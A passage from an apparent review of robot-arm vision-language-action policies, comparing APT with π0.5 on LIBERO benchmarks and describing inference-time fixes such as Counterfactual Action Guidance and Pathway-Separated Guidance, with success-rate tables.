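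The reasoning is that the expert enters stage 2 with a good vision-only solution, so it can reduce its loss further by using language. But the order of training doesn't change the data, so the instruction can still lower the loss by no more than $\varepsilon$. Only experiments can show whether the new order helps the expert learn more from that small difference.

In the clearest experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a named object and place it in a named container. Both versions in the table also fine-tune the vision-language model, so the comparison isolates the effect of training order.

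| Test | Without stage 1, success (%) | With stage 1, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects and containers | 88 | 98 |
| New objects | 56 | 84 |
| New containers | 66 | 92 |
| New objects and surroundings | 34 | 58 |

On a real arm, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 pick-and-place trials with new objects, compared with 36 for π0.5. Both policies could carry out two familiar tasks when they received the instructions one at a time. When a single instruction described both tasks, π0.5 nearly always failed because it kept repeating the first one, whereas APT still did well. Following a long route description is similar, but Xu and colleagues tested only tabletop tasks and note that APT has no explicit long-term memory.

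An independent test casts doubt on part of APT's advantage over π0.5. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both models on LIBERO-PRO, which alters LIBERO either by naming a different object in an unchanged scene or by moving the objects while keeping the instruction. The table averages success over the three task groups that both studies used. Xu and colleagues' figures are for the version of APT that also fine-tunes the vision-language model.

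| Study | Test | APT (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Different object named | 33.0 | 0.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different object named | 30.9 | 29.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | Objects moved | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Objects moved | 18.8 | 31.7 |

The studies report similar performance for APT on a newly named object, but their results for π0.5 differ by 29 points. In Zhang and colleagues' results, APT has almost no advantage on new instructions and does considerably worse when objects move. They may have tested a different version of APT, but that would not explain the difference for π0.5. The pick-and-place experiment is still the better evidence about the order of training because it compares two versions of the same model.

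APT adds a pretraining stage of 100,000 steps. Its tests don't isolate direction words, because the new instructions mostly change objects, containers or combinations of tasks.

### Correcting robot arms without retraining the policy

Two studies of robot arms change how a trained policy computes its actions. Neither includes navigation.

*When Vision Overrides Language* introduced LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that keeps familiar LIBERO scenes but asks for different tasks that are also possible there. With the new instructions, π0.5 touched the correct object in 30.8% of trials and completed the requested task in 13.2%. It still completed the scene's original task in 60.9%.

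The proposed remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), predicts the action with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}).$$

Suppose an arm would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 2 cm to the left when asked for an object on the right. With $\omega = 1.5$, the value used for π0.5, the result is $10 + 1.5 \times (2 - 10) = -2$, or 2 cm to the right.

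On LIBERO-CF, CAG raised π0.5's task success to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained vision-only model made the instruction-free prediction. That model increased memory use from 8.5 to 16.5 GB. Both versions increased the time per prediction from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

One experiment with a real robot arm isolated position words more cleanly than any of the navigation tests. Three identical cups stood in a row, so nouns could not identify the target. The training data had 20 demonstrations for the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. When asked for the left or right cup, π0.5 chose correctly in 5 of 20 trials and took the middle cup in the other 15. With CAG, it chose correctly in 7 of 20, a difference too small to interpret.

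More balanced data may have helped more. CAG succeeded in 13 of 20 trials with two demonstrations for each outer cup, but failed in all 20 with none. The policy apparently couldn't apply whatever pretraining had taught it about "left" and "right" without at least a few examples. "Left" refers to a cup's position here, so the result may not carry over to turns.

Zhang and colleagues found a reason exaggerating the whole instruction can backfire. They moved objects and recorded where six models first closed the gripper. Some models returned to a familiar place regardless of the instruction. Others used the instruction but reached for the place where the named object had been during training, instead of for the object itself.

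In π0.5, attention from the object's name followed the moved object, but the arm usually still went to the old location. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues separately blocked two pathways in the network. In the grounding pathway, the instruction influences how the model processes the image, and the image then influences the action. In the direct pathway, the part of the network that produces the action receives the instruction directly.

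| Connections blocked | Correct reaches for moved objects |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 of 200 |
| Direct pathway | 64 of 200 |

The model was therefore already using visual grounding, but the direct pathway often overrode it with a remembered location. Ordinary tests don't reveal this conflict. When the objects were in their usual places, the model still reached correctly in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked. The result also makes *GuidedNav*'s attention maps weaker evidence about its actions, since a model can attend to the right object and still go somewhere else.

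The remedy, Pathway-Separated Guidance, amplifies the effect of the grounding pathway and subtracts that of the direct one. On the LIBERO-PRO tasks that move target objects such as milk and soup, it raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. When the instruction named a different object in an unchanged scene, success rose only from 29.6% to 34.3%. The method needs no training but adds computation to every prediction. It also lowered success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 95.2%, while CAG lowered it to 87.7% in the same test.

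Pathway-Separated Guidance could make a navigation policy worse at following directions such as "turn left." It amplifies the signal from words in noun phrases, which the model can link to something in the image. "Turn left" often has no corresponding object, so the policy might depend on the direct pathway to carry it out. Subtracting that pathway's effect could then make the policy better at finding the piano but worse at turning left there. Zhang and colleagues did not test direction words separately, so this remains a hypothesis.
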